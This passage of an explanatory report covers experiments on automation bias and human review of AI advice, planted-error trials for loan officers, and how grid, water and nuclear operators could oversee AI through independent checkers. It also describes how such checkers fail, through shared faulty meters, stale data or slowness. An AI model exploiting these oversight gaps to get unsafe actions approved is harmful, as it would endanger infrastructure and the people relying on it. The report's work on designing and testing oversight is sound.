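A lender that wants to refuse people on a language model's score alone would therefore struggle to show that its letters are accurate. For the other models, the sign-off covers one version, one baseline and one set of phrases. When the bank changes any of these, the validator has to repeat the tests that depend on it.

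## Checking that an explanation helps its user catch errors

A validator has time to test an explanation against the model, but a loan officer reviewing the model's recommendations has only a few minutes for each. Even an accurate explanation can fail to help the officer catch a mistake, because the officer may trust it too much, ignore it, or have no time to compare it with the applicant's file.

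Automation bias makes the first problem likely. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake it causes. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission errors when they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Explanations can help only with commission errors, because when the software gives no alert, it gives no explanation either.

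Automation bias, first described in aviation, affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

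People also ignore good advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct suggestion only about half the time.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

An organisation needs to measure both the share of correct AI advice that its staff accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. Someone who accepts everything scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second.

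Suppose loan officers decide 100 applications, and the software's advice is right in 90 of them. The officers can only approve or refuse, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% of 90 = 76.5 | 95% of 90 = 85.5 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 50% of 10 = 5 | 20% of 10 = 2 |
| Correct decisions | 81.5 | 87.5 |

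The bank employs the officers to catch errors, and with the explanations they catch two instead of five. A bank that looked only at the bottom row would miss this and conclude that the explanations work. The officers would have made 90 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation, so they add nothing to average accuracy.

With explanations, the officers reject nine fewer correct recommendations but accept three more incorrect ones. The explanations do more harm than good if accepting an incorrect recommendation is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

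It also depends on how often the software is right:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice people accept, and r is the share of wrong advice they reject. With the rates in the table, explanations raise accuracy only when p is above 75 percent. If a recession cut p to 60 percent, explanations would lower accuracy from 71 percent to 65 percent. The loss would grow as p fell further, when the bank would most need its officers to catch errors.

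### Experiments with the general public

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in those studies the AI alone did better than people using it. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy.

"Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?" reports studies with 1,626 online participants and an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw which words had influenced the recommendation were right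 88 percent of the time.

Explanations gave no significant gain on any of the three tasks. They generally made people more likely to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The exception was the book reviews, where highlighting the words behind the AI's answer helped people correct its mistakes. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they may therefore have learned to rely on the AI less.

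An interpretable model can have the same problem as a post-hoc explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, with two or eight inputs, while for others the model was a black box.

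People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. A warning that an applicant is unlike those in the training data may likewise be more useful to a loan officer than a display of the whole scorecard.

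### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Providing explanations made no significant difference.

The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classified birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. If so, an explanation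 can do little to help a reviewer who does not know the job.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since automated their analysis and extended it to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. However, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the earlier analysis.

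The researchers treat this result in favor of explanations as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ in other ways too. The officers in the 100-case example also made larger gains with explanations, while catching fewer errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, measured the two rates separately. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

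### Experiments with doctors

The work of online workers who judge beer reviews has little in common with that of engineers or loan officers. Experiments with doctors are closer to professional work of this kind, and several recent ones use large language models.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on images of skin disease. Explanations written by a language model improved the public's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, but Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did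 best when given the prediction without an explanation.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study of brain scans with a similar result. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they had an AI's predictions. Adding images that highlighted what had influenced the AI brought it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

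Doctors sometimes follow bad advice from AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis. Less experienced people may be more vulnerable. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant benefit.

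Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

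Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice only weakly support this. The figures below are ranges because the researchers split the cases by whether the explanation itself was correct.

| Format of the advice | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
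| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They did better overall partly because they followed right diagnoses more often, and partly because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it did not. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers statistically adjusted for that difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses were equally right or wrong in all three formats.

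The experiment is better evidence against showing doctors a list of five possibilities. Radiologists who saw one followed the model's top suggestion even when it was wrong, although the list is supposed to keep their minds open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people follow advice because they have not yet thought about the case, an organisation could have them think about it before they see the advice. In the third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate every price before they saw the model. People who then saw the model's formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who did not.

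In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea more directly by asking 199 people to identify which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

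| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The delays more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, without lowering overall accuracy. But people still did much worse on those cases than people without AI. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not specifically support having people decide first. It also cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanations, because no group received advice without them.

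When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. A bank that chose the screen design its officers preferred could easily pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

Later evidence on delaying the AI's advice is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. By contrast, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports no significant improvement in overall performance when people had to ask for advice or saw it only if they disagreed with the AI. People who asked for advice were unsure and followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors only if the doctors had not yet formed a view. Making people decide first may therefore help them reject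 wrong advice but also make them reject more correct advice, so an organisation has to measure both.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Laboratory tests can underestimate or overestimate how well experts catch an AI's errors at work. Defenders of explanations can point out that participants have little at stake, often know nothing about the subject, and cannot call a colleague. The skin disease study supports this argument, since its physicians resisted advice that misled the public. But tests can also make people look better than they are, because an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time keeps its users alert. An officer who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row may hardly read the next one.

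Overseeing AI well also seems to depend on knowledge of the work rather than of AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on programming tasks, some with hidden or obvious defects. People who rated themselves better at the programming language were better overseers, but experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

Some explanations are easier to check than others. People defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A loan officer who reads that an applicant's "overall profile indicates elevated risk" can only agree or disagree. But if the screen shows an income of $2,100 a month beside the payslip line it came from, he can see in seconds that the software has mistaken two weeks' pay for a month's.

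The evidence that explanations can help users catch errors is encouraging but thin. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Highlighting the relevant text did not, but this shows only that it did no extra harm. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

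*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, does cite a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also links over-reliance to reassuring explanations and time pressure. Explanations can evidently help some people in some jobs, but an organisation cannot tell from published averages whether they help its own staff.

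### A trial before deployment

A fairly small experiment can test whether an explanation helps its user catch errors. For example, a bank that wants its loan officers to review a model's recommendations could recruit 40 officers and randomly assign half to see each recommendation with an explanation and half to see the recommendation alone. If the bank can spare the staff, a third group working without the model would show whether the model helps at all.

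Each loan officer decides 120 old applications, 12 of which contain a planted error that changes the recommendation. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing how people and AI check scientific work, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then introducing one known change. Lenders need this method because loan outcomes don't reliably show whether a decision was right. A sensible loan can still default, and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

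The bank should plant mistakes that nobody could dispute in a loan file, such as a misread income, a debt counted twice, or a missed payment by someone else with the same name. It should run the altered file through the real model and explanation method, because officers might more easily spot the flaw in an explanation written by hand. The file must contain enough evidence for a careful officer to find the mistake.

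Some of the planted errors should be subtle. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 55 percent of the largest planted errors but only 29 percent of the smallest. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even after noticing a problem, so the bank should record each officer's final decision as well as any doubts he had.

Officers should work at their normal pace, with the usual interruptions, and some should take the test at the end of a shift. The first 20 or so applications should contain no planted errors, so that officers come to trust the software as they would at work. An error in one application out of ten may be more than they normally see. The bank can correct the average for this by using its real error rate in the accuracy formula, but it cannot correct for officers being more alert than usual.

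The bank again sets the pass mark in advance. It might require officers with explanations to accept at least 90 percent of right recommendations, reject at least 70 percent of wrong ones, and catch at least as many errors as the comparison group. Each group sees 240 wrong recommendations, so a difference of less than about nine percentage points in the share of errors caught could be due to chance. That margin is larger if some officers are much better than others.

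Suppose the officers accept enough of the right advice, and the results for the planted errors are these:

| Planted error | Rejected without explanations | Rejected with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Misread income | 50% | 85% |
| Debt counted twice | 50% | 80% |
| Another person's missed payment | 50% | 15% |
| All planted errors | 50% | 60% |

The explanations helped overall but fell short of the 70 percent mark because of the result in the third row. "Missed a payment last year" is such a common reason for refusal that officers stopped checking. The bank could show the name and address on the payment record beside the reason, then repeat the trial with new cases and officers who have not seen the old ones.

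The bank can test a warning, or a screen that makes officers decide before seeing the model's output, in the same way. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of one such prompt with 72 physicians. If no version reaches the pass mark, the bank should not count its officers' review as a safeguard against the model's errors and will need another way to catch them.

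## Approving an AI system for a power, water or nuclear control room

Before a power company approves an AI system for a control room, it has to decide how operators will check the output and what will protect the equipment if they don't. A bank whose loan officers miss too many errors can stop using the software until it has a better screen, but a power company has to keep the grid running while it fixes the problem, and the first sign of an error may be a blackout.

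### Why operators want grounds before acting

In a grid control room, a few people watch readings of power flows, voltages and switch positions from thousands of sensors. They can open and close switches, ask power stations to produce more or less and, as a last resort, disconnect customers.

A power line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and may touch a tree. A relay then disconnects it, and its power moves at once to the remaining lines. If that overloads a second line, that line may disconnect too, and the failure can cascade. In August 2003 a cascade cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Lines in Ohio had been failing for an hour while a software fault kept alarms from reaching the local operators. Once the last important line disconnected, the collapse took about seven minutes.

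Grid operators try to prevent cascading failures by running the grid so that losing any single line or generator would not overload anything else. They usually have minutes to restore that margin after something changes, and almost no time once a cascade starts. Reactor crews rely on automatic systems to shut the reactor down within seconds, then work through written procedures. Water operators often have hours because their tanks hold a reserve, although a valve that closes too fast can burst a pipe.

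Grid operators in North America must be certified and US reactor operators must be individually licensed, so they have personal reasons to want to be able to justify what they do. They are also used to equipment they can understand. According to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their panels. They can usually spot a faulty reading by comparing it with another instrument. Operators can't memorise the logic of a black-box model, and the regulators expect some to second-guess it and others to stop checking it.

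Control room work is also getting harder. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, found in its 2026 review that new risks were reducing the grid's margin for error, according to the American Public Power Association. The engineering association CIGRE set up a working group on machine learning in grid operation partly because operators face too much data and a growing mental load, and an explanation that takes three minutes to read adds to that load.

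### Forecasts, alarms, recommendations and automatic control

AI can do four jobs in a control room, and each needs a different explanation.

| Job | Usual time to check the output | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, weather effects or equipment wear | Minutes to weeks | A range, the main inputs, and a warning when conditions are unlike the training data |
| Sorting alarms | Seconds to minutes | Which sensor reacted first, and which alarms the software has hidden |
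| Recommending an action | Minutes | The problem, the effect of the action, and a way to check both |
| Controlling equipment | None | A global explanation before approval, and records afterwards |

**Forecasting** is the easiest job to approve, because operators can compare yesterday's forecast with what happened. But a forecast can affect safety indirectly. The nuclear regulators describe software that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. As a result, the turbine shuts down unexpectedly more often, which forces the reactor to shut down and puts extra demands on its safety systems. Nobody would have classed the software as a safety system, so whoever approves a forecast has to consider how people will use it.

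The usefulness of **alarm sorting** depends heavily on how rare real faults are. Suppose software examines 100,000 batches of sensor readings a month, of which 20 contain a real fault. If it detects 95 percent of the faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy batches, it produces 19 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are real. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from six other countries, advises operators to compare true and false alarms in this way. Naming the sensor behind each alarm helps operators dismiss false ones faster, but with about 50 false alarms for every true one, they will probably stop reading the alarms.

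Alarms that the software filters out are more dangerous, because the operator gets no explanation for them. The operator needs a list of these alarms and a way to switch the filter off.

Recommended actions benefit most from explanation, because the operator has the time and authority to refuse them. Automatic control benefits least. If software acts within half a second, the operator can't read an explanation before it acts. The nuclear regulators distinguish automation, which follows rules written in advance, from autonomy, which lets a system respond to situations nobody programmed. A protective relay is automated, and engineers can list everything it will do, but they can't do this for a neural network that adjusts voltages, however good its record.

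### Binding rules and voluntary advice

NERC writes reliability standards that are mandatory in the United States and most of Canada. They require grid companies to use certified operators and to assess at least every 30 minutes whether the grid could survive the loss of a line or generator. The companies are responsible for the state of the grid whatever software they use. The standards do not specifically require an explanation of an AI output. NERC also published an advisory white paper in 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time operations.

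One binding standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a baseline of the software on important systems and to control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a supplier can update its model, and so change how a tool behaves, without changing anything in that baseline. The utility may then be using a system it never approved. To prevent this, a contract can require notice of every model update, and the utility can rerun its tests before accepting one.

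US nuclear rules are similarly general. Only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls, and a plant's owner has to evaluate changes to the plant and get prior approval for some of them. The NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in 2024 and found them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that might need clarification. (Like the bank regulators, it now calls AI "super intelligence".)

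The NRC may soon make it easier to install digital equipment. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), a November 2026 draft removes wording that seemed to rule out some digital changes to the systems that shut a reactor down. Allowing these changes would not mean allowing AI, because digital equipment can run entirely on fixed rules.

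New York has chosen to collect information first. In September 2026, its Public Service Commission took up a requirement for utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utilities use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, among other tasks, according to King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) describes regulators' concern that relying on AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The reports will go to the regulator, so they may do little to help the operator on shift. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for infrastructure will apply from December 2027.

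The most detailed documents are the least binding:

| Source | Force | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Binding | Certified operators, regular assessments, control of software changes |
| NRC regulations | Binding | Licensed operators, evaluation of plant changes; no separate explanation duty for AI |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | A person involved in active control, fallback to systems without AI, logs of AI decisions |
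| CNSC, ONR and NRC | Neither requirement nor guidance | The simplest suitable technology, conventional limits on AI outputs, analysis of how the AI could fail |

CISA and its partners advise utilities to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its outputs. They also suggest training staff to check outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. They say explanation tools help developers understand a model, but call it "an open question" whether the tools are adequate for industrial control. A utility therefore cannot cite this guidance as evidence that a product's SHAP charts will help its operators.

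The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They are concerned that a language model can produce a plausible but false reading or reason, and that an operator under pressure may act on it.

The nuclear regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. Systems are hardest to justify when their failure could seriously affect safety and people cannot verify their output in time. For these, either the AI must work properly or something more robust must contain its failure. No specific standard covers an AI aid for reactor operators, so the regulators would expect the plant to start from the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, identify the gaps that arise because the aid uses AI, and find another way to manage the risk from those gaps.

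### Guidance for water utilities

Water companies have less guidance on AI in control systems. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from the US water sector's security information centre, passes the CISA document on to the centre's members. This notice is about the closest the sector has to guidance of its own. The CISA document fits the sector reasonably well, since CISA and its partners include dams and wastewater treatment in its scope.

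Drinking water rules require a utility to achieve certain results, such as staying within the US limit of 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and an operator can use the same limit to check an AI system's advice. Suppose a plant treats 10 million litres a day and adds 20 kilograms of chlorine, or 2 milligrams per litre. The software recommends 60 kilograms because a sensor indicates that almost no chlorine remains in the treated water. The new dose, 6 milligrams per litre, will put the water over the limit unless something in it is consuming a lot of chlorine. The sensor reading is the useful explanation because the operator can test a sample by hand within minutes to find out whether the sensor is broken. The operator does not need to know how the software weighed its other inputs.

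### Checking advice about two power lines

Some recommendations are easier to check than to explain. Suppose two identical lines connect the same two substations. Each carries 300 megawatts (MW) and can carry 500. The software advises moving 100 MW to a southern route, and could show the operator either of two explanations:

> Move 100 MW to the southern route. Main factors: flow on line A (38%), time of day (21%), forecast wind (17%).

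> If line A fails, line B will carry 600 MW, and its limit is 500 MW. Moving 100 MW to the southern route now would leave line B with 500 MW after the failure. The southern route would then carry 350 MW of its 400 MW capacity.

The first explanation is a feature attribution. It may be entirely faithful to the model, but the operator can't check the 38 percent against any instrument, and he still doesn't know what could go wrong. The second explanation identifies the failure, the overload and the effect of the action. The operator can check all three with a power-flow calculation, which control rooms use every day to predict how electricity will divide among the lines.

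In its simplest form, the flow on a line is

flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at the two ends of a line. The difference between them drives power along the line, somewhat as a pressure difference drives water through a pipe. The reactance, x, measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. The two lines connect the same two points and have the same reactance, so each carries half of the 600 MW.

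To predict the effect of a failure, the software uses

flow on B after the failure = f_B + d × f_A

where f_A and f_B are the flows before it and d is the share of line A's flow that moves to line B. With no other route between the two substations, d is 1:

- Without the action: 300 + 300 = 600 MW, which is 100 over the limit.
- With the action: 250 + 250 = 500 MW, which is exactly at the limit.

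The calculation can also show that the advice is wrong. Suppose a weaker third route would pick up a fifth of line A's flow, so that d is 0.8. Line B would then carry 540 MW after the failure, and moving about 44 MW off the pair would be enough. If the software still recommended moving 100 MW, that would be more than twice the necessary change, and changing power stations' output costs money.

Even when the arithmetic is right, the operator still has decisions to make. The recommended action leaves no margin, so if the two lines have to carry another 20 MW half an hour later, a failure would overload line B again. He might move 120 MW instead. Or, if line B can carry 620 MW for 15 minutes before it overheats and the power stations can respond in that time, he could wait and move the power only if line A fails. He would not see either option if the explanation said only "overload risk".

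The check doesn't require anyone to inspect the model's internals, so it is the same for a scorecard as for a neural network with a billion parameters. However, the check only establishes that the action would deal with the failure the AI system identified. Another failure may be more urgent, and the operator learns about it from the control room's ordinary software, which runs the calculation for every important line and generator in turn.

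### AI agents that run simulated grids

Researchers have tested whether AI can find such actions by itself. The best-known effort is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Each competitor submits an AI agent to run a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The agent can switch power lines on or off, rearrange connections inside substations and change generator output. The run ends early if the grid collapses.

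Rearranging a substation is attractive because it costs almost nothing compared with paying power stations to change their output. But even a modest grid allows tens of thousands of arrangements, and people tend to use only the few they know well. In the 2020 rounds, successful teams mostly trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Some agents in those rounds also had to cope with an opponent that disconnected lines.

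Those agents usually did nothing while every line was well within its limits. When a line approached its limits, the agent's opaque network produced a shortlist of actions. A simulator, which people can inspect, predicted the effects of those actions, and the agent picked one that relieved the line.

A 2021 round added a simple form of explanation: an agent could warn an imaginary operator that it was about to lose control, and had to indicate which part of the grid was in trouble. It had a limited budget for the operator's attention, so it could not score well by raising alarms constantly. A well-timed warning that names the region in trouble is probably more useful to an operator than a reason for every action.

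The results do not transfer directly to a real grid, because the agents tested their actions on much the same software that scored them, and a real grid always differs from its simulation. The agents also did not have to persuade a human operator. RTE and others have since worked on assistants for human controllers through AI4REALNET, a European project that covers railways and air traffic as well as power grids. In the United States, the national laboratory PNNL has worked on reinforcement learning for emergency grid control, and another laboratory, NREL, has proposed eGridGPT, a language model for grid operators. NREL's report refers to recognition-primed decisions, a theory that experts under pressure recognise a situation from experience and take the first action that seems workable. If operators decide this way, an explanation should start with the kind of trouble they are in, because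 they will recognise it.

Operating companies are more cautious. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, described its AI trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and concluded that the technology has enormous potential that will take time to realize.

There is little evidence that explanations help working operators catch bad advice, but control rooms are unusually well suited to testing whether they do. Grid and reactor crews already train on simulators that reproduce their screens and alarms. A utility could run the planted-error trial from the previous section on these simulators, for example by freezing one sensor in some scenarios and measuring how often crews reject the resulting advice and how long they take. The time matters because a crew that had 10 minutes to find the fault and took 12 has failed, which an accuracy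 score would not show.

### Using an independent check in place of an explanation

If a calculation can test an action without opening the model, a utility might not need an explanation at all. It could let an opaque model propose actions and have separate, verified software block the unsafe ones. The blocking rule for a grid might be:

flow on line l after failure k ≤ limit of line l

for every line l and every failure k on a list. Engineers can inspect and test this rule as they would any conventional software. The nuclear regulators recommend much the same arrangement, in which conventional systems limit what an AI component can put out, so that trust rests on the whole design and not on the AI.

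They have a strong reason for this. No method exists to calculate how often an AI component will fail, and they consider testing alone inadequate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, a plant with no other evidence would need about 30,000 consecutive tests without a failure. Every test would have to represent real conditions, and the plant would have to start again after retraining the model. If a conventional limiter already meets that standard, the plant can show that the system meets it even while assuming that the AI is always wrong.

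The arrangement can fail in several ways, however.

**The checker does not model the fault.** The two lines in the example may hang from the same towers, so a single storm could bring down both, but a check that removes one line at a time would still approve the 100 MW move. New equipment can also behave in ways that older models leave out. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) describes a NERC alert about large computing loads, which have suddenly cut their demand or caused oscillations within seconds. The simple power-flow calculation predicts where electricity settles after a change, so it would not show an oscillation.

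A checker is much less independent than it seems if it relies on the same faulty meters as the model. Suppose the meters on both lines read 300 MW but the true flow on each is 340 MW. The model recommends moving 100 MW, and the checker also calculates that line B would be at its limit after a failure. In fact, line B would carry 580 MW. Comparing separate measurements helps, because the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, and a gap of 80 MW would be hard to miss.

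The checker can also work from incomplete or outdated data about the grid. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the organisation that oversaw the region had software to estimate the state of the grid and test possible failures. The software was missing the status of a line that had gone out of service. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn automatic updates back on, and the tool was of little use until about two minutes before the collapse began.

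**Checking an AI system's proposed actions can take too long.** If a grid has 2,000 possible failures to test and each calculation takes 5 milliseconds, checking one action takes 10 seconds. Checking 50 candidates one after another takes more than eight minutes, which leaves an operator with a ten-minute limit less than two minutes to decide. More computers can shorten this by checking candidates in parallel, but a ten-second check is still too slow for an action that must happen within one second. Utilities handle such cases by working out safe ranges in advance and leaving the fastest responses to conventional protection systems.

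Blocking the action is also dangerous, because in an emergency every available action may break some limit. For example, disconnecting one town could save the region but briefly overload a line, and a strict checker would forbid it. The operator needs the authority to override the block, and needs to know which limit the action would break and by how much. The checker therefore has to report both, even if the model provides no explanation.

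An independent check is a good substitute for an explanation when engineers can calculate a recommendation's effects from trustworthy data before anyone has to act. It does not work for a warning that a transformer will fail next month, because no standard calculation can confirm that. The maintenance crew would need to know which reading triggered the warning so they could inspect the transformer.

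Engineers can also limit a language model to explaining faults that other software has diagnosed. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in which physics-based models identify a fault. A second component sets out the reasoning and restricts what a language model can say about it, and the language model explains the fault to operators in ordinary words. If the explanation is badly worded, operators can still check the diagnosis. This seems a better use of a language model than asking it for the diagnosis.

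### Systems in use

The most widespread AI in US nuclear plants is a search tool. The company Atomic Canyon installed one at California's Diablo Canyon plant in 2024. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes this as reportedly the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The tool was meant to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

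In August 2026, the company and industry groups launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) after a six-month pilot. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that NIVA helps plant operators navigate huge numbers of documents. Operators of most of the country's 94 reactors have accepted some form of AI, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

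The best explanation a search tool can give is the document it found, because an engineer can read it directly. But if the tool summarizes the wrong revision of a procedure, someone could still turn the wrong valve. In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation to the NRC's AI symposium, Austin (2026) labels every screenshot of the assistant "unverified output". A plant would do well to put the same label on its operators' screens.

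Grid operators use machine learning mostly for forecasting and advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers forecasting as well as decision support that would give operators real-time recommendations. Direct control is rarer, but CISA and its partners report that some modern local controllers run small, pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Protection engineers are studying similar uses. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* includes among the emerging ones the identification of faults that draw too little current for ordinary relays to detect.

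| Type of system | Advice to operators | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as relays | Routine | Routine, including reactor shutdown |
| Small predictive models | In use for forecasts and anomaly detection | In some local controllers |
| Large opaque predictive models | Acceptable if tests support them and operators can check the output | Hard to justify unless a conventional system limits the output |
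| Reinforcement-learning agents | Research, often with a simulator to screen actions | Mostly simulated grids |
| Large language models | In use for searching documents | CISA and its partners advise against them for safety decisions |

None of the North American documents bans a type of model. A utility that wanted a neural network to run its substations would have to satisfy itself that a simpler system would catch the network's mistakes, and would have to persuade its regulator of this after an accident. Most utilities have evidently decided to use AI only for advice for now.

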